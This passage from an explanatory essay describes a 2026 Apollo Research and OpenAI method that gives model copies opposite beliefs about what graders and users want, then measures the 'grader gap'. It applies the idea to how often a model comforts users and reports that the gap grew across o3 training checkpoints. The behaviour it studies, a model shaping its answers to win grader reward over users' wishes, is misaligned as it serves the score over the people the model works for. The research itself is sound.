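A different sort of test asks what a model's comforting manner responds to now. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, train two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that its grader prefers a certain feature and that its users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The difference in behaviour is the grader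 gap:

`grader gap = rate when the grader wants the feature − rate when the other party wants it`

The experiments mostly used features of computer code, such as two ways of writing a loop. For therapeutic speech, one copy of the model could learn that graders reward comfort while users want plain answers, and the other copy could learn the opposite. If the first copy comforts people in 60% of its answers and the second in 20%, the 40-point gap means the model adapts how often it comforts people to what it believes graders want. If the figures were reversed, it would be following users. If both copies comforted people 40% of the time, the behavior wouldn't depend on either belief.

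In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow across four checkpoints, from early to late, in a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They also tested the method on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They trained three versions of it to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified which one each version favoured. Outsiders could therefore try the comfort version of the method on an open model.

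No one appears to have done so, and the result would need careful interpretation. A model that comforts people out of a habit it learned by imitation, without any belief about graders, would show no gap even if a reward had strengthened the habit. A large gap would suggest that the model comforts people because it expects a better score, but it wouldn't show that anyone had meant to reward comfort.
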